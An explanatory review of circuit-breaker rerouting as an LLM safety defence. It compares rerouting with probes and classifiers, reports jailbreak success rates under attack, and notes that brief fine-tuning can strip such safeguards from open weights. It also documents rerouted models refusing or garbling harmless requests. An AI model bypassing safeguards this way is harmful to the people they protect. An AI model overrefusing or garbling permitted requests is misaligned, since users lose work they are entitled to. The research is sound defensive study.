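The user may get a normal refusal, or may see an answer begin and then turn into meaningless text. Zou and colleagues say this breakdown is common when someone attacks the model. By then the user has already seen any harmful text that came before it, as happens when a classifier stops an answer late. The method doesn't end the answer, so the nonsense can continue until the model finishes or reaches a length limit. They suggest that training could steer harmful activations towards a refusal or the marker that ends an answer, but leave this to future work.

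### Results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, without an attack and under nine kinds of attack. Circuit-breaker training cut the average share of harmful requests that succeeded from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. A version of Mistral trained against one specific attack averaged 31.7%. Circuit-breaker training lowered scores for conversation and general knowledge by less than 1%.

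The method also worked when the model could take actions. The team tested Llama 3 on 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools and forced it to begin each reply with a tool call. The original model complied with 82% of the requests and the rerouted one with 14%.

After circuit-breaker training, the share of 500 ordinary WildChat requests that Llama 3 refused or answered with garbled text rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, an increase of 20 requests. For Mistral, the share rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The models and traffic differ, but a four-point rise would be hard to accept in a widely used product.

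The paper also directly compares rerouting with activation probes. The team trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe on the same examples, and replaced the answer with a refusal if a probe flagged any token. It set the thresholds so that the probes raised about as many false alarms on WildChat as rerouting did. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, without an attack and under four kinds of attack.

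| Model | No added safeguard | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did better on average, though the neural-network probe beat it in two of the five Mistral tests. The attackers didn't know about the probes and didn't try to deceive them, so the probes' results are probably too favourable. Even so, most of the protection came from monitoring activations throughout the answer, which an operator can do without changing the model.

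### Later tests of robustness

Rerouting hasn't worked equally well on all newer models. Chua and colleagues applied it to two and tested each against four kinds of attack. The attacks' average success rate fell from 43% to 12% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 63% to 51% on Qwen 2.5 7B. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, notes that the evidence for circuit breakers comes from selected models and attacks.

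The 2024 work focused on conversations with a single request. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to training examples in which the harmful request develops over several turns. On Llama 3 8B, the success rates of three multi-turn attacks fell from 25–58.5% to 0.5–16.5%, but refusals of harmless prompts in OR-Bench rose from 8% to 36%.

Lu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the similar activations of harmless and harmful answers on the same dangerous subject. A question about what a drug does to the body can resemble a request to make it, so disrupting the model's response to the request also disrupts its response to the question. The team added harmless answers on dangerous subjects to the preserved set, and introduced a third loss that pushes the activations of harmless and harmful answers apart. Wrong refusals on OR-Bench returned to 8%, while protection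 stayed almost the same. On another test set, the rate of wrong refusals was still about twice the original model's.

### Harmless answers turned into nonsense

The version of Llama 3 that the 2024 team released shows how much these results depend on the training examples. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that it answered 52.4% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, compared with 92% for the original model. On XSTest, it did as well as the original, probably because XSTest was in its preserved set and so mostly measured behavior the model had been trained to keep.

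Yousefpour and colleagues also trained their own rerouted Llama 3, which answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts and resisted attacks about equally well. But they took some of their training data from WildJailbreak, so their model had the same kind of advantage on that test. Neither model's score on familiar prompts measures how it would treat unfamiliar kinds of harmless questions.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports wrong-refusal rates of 16.5% to 27% for circuit breakers on four models, lower in each case than for ordinary refusal training. Chua and colleagues found rates close to or below those of the original models. But counting refusals can miss much of the damage, because a test that looks only for refusals may count a garbled answer as a success.

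*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with the Benign Garble Rate, the share of harmless requests that get gibberish in reply. On OR-Bench, which consists of prompts that sound dangerous, the rate was 77% for Llama 3 with circuit breakers and 22.1% for Mistral. These rates don't apply to everyday use, where the 2024 team found far less disruption, but they suggest that a toxicology student could find the model nearly unusable.

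These five evaluations all come from researchers proposing a rival method, who had less reason to find the best settings for circuit breakers. Yousefpour and colleagues got better results with their own version, which suggests that careful retraining can avoid some of the damage. However, *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which also proposes a defence, describes rerouting as surprisingly strong against attacks but prone to refusing too much, so the complaint has persisted for two years.

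### Rerouting compared with an external classifier

Only someone with access to the model's weights can apply rerouting, so a company that uses a model through another firm's interface can add a text classifier but not rerouting. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier, but rerouting is part of the weights themselves.

That protection is fragile, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a few hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards of this type. They got more durable results by removing dangerous biology texts from the data before training a model from scratch. Such a model can still use dangerous information included in the prompt, and rerouting helped prevent this. None of the defences they tested,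 alone or combined, withstood every attack.

When a classifier stops an answer, the operator can record the time, the score and often the type of harm. Rerouting produces only text, so the operator has to infer that it happened from a refusal or from an answer that stops making sense.

Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects rerouting from the activations, and using it to stop the answer and tell the user why. They observed that the activation vectors often grow much larger in magnitude once rerouting takes effect. A probe could check for this without running the original model alongside, but it would need a threshold, and the operator would again be running a small classifier.

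Rerouting is also harder to adjust than a classifier. An operator can change a classifier's threshold in minutes and set different ones for different services, but the strength of rerouting is fixed when training ends. Changing it, or adding a new type of harm, means preparing examples, training again (likely the shortest step, at 20 minutes) and rechecking the whole model, since the new weights affect every answer.

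A false alarm from rerouting could turn the first-aid paragraph of a harmless pesticide answer into nonsense, whereas one from a classifier would cut the answer short. The user might mistake the nonsense for a software fault, and the operator might never find out, because its records would show a completed answer.

In 2024, Zou and colleagues also argued that input and output filters were cumbersome and took a lot of computation, while rerouting added none to each answer. That advantage has since shrunk. Anthropic estimated that its combination of a probe and a text classifier would add only about 1% to the computation. An operator that controls the weights can use rerouting and a probe together, as the 2024 paper proposes, but would have to train the probe on the rerouted model.
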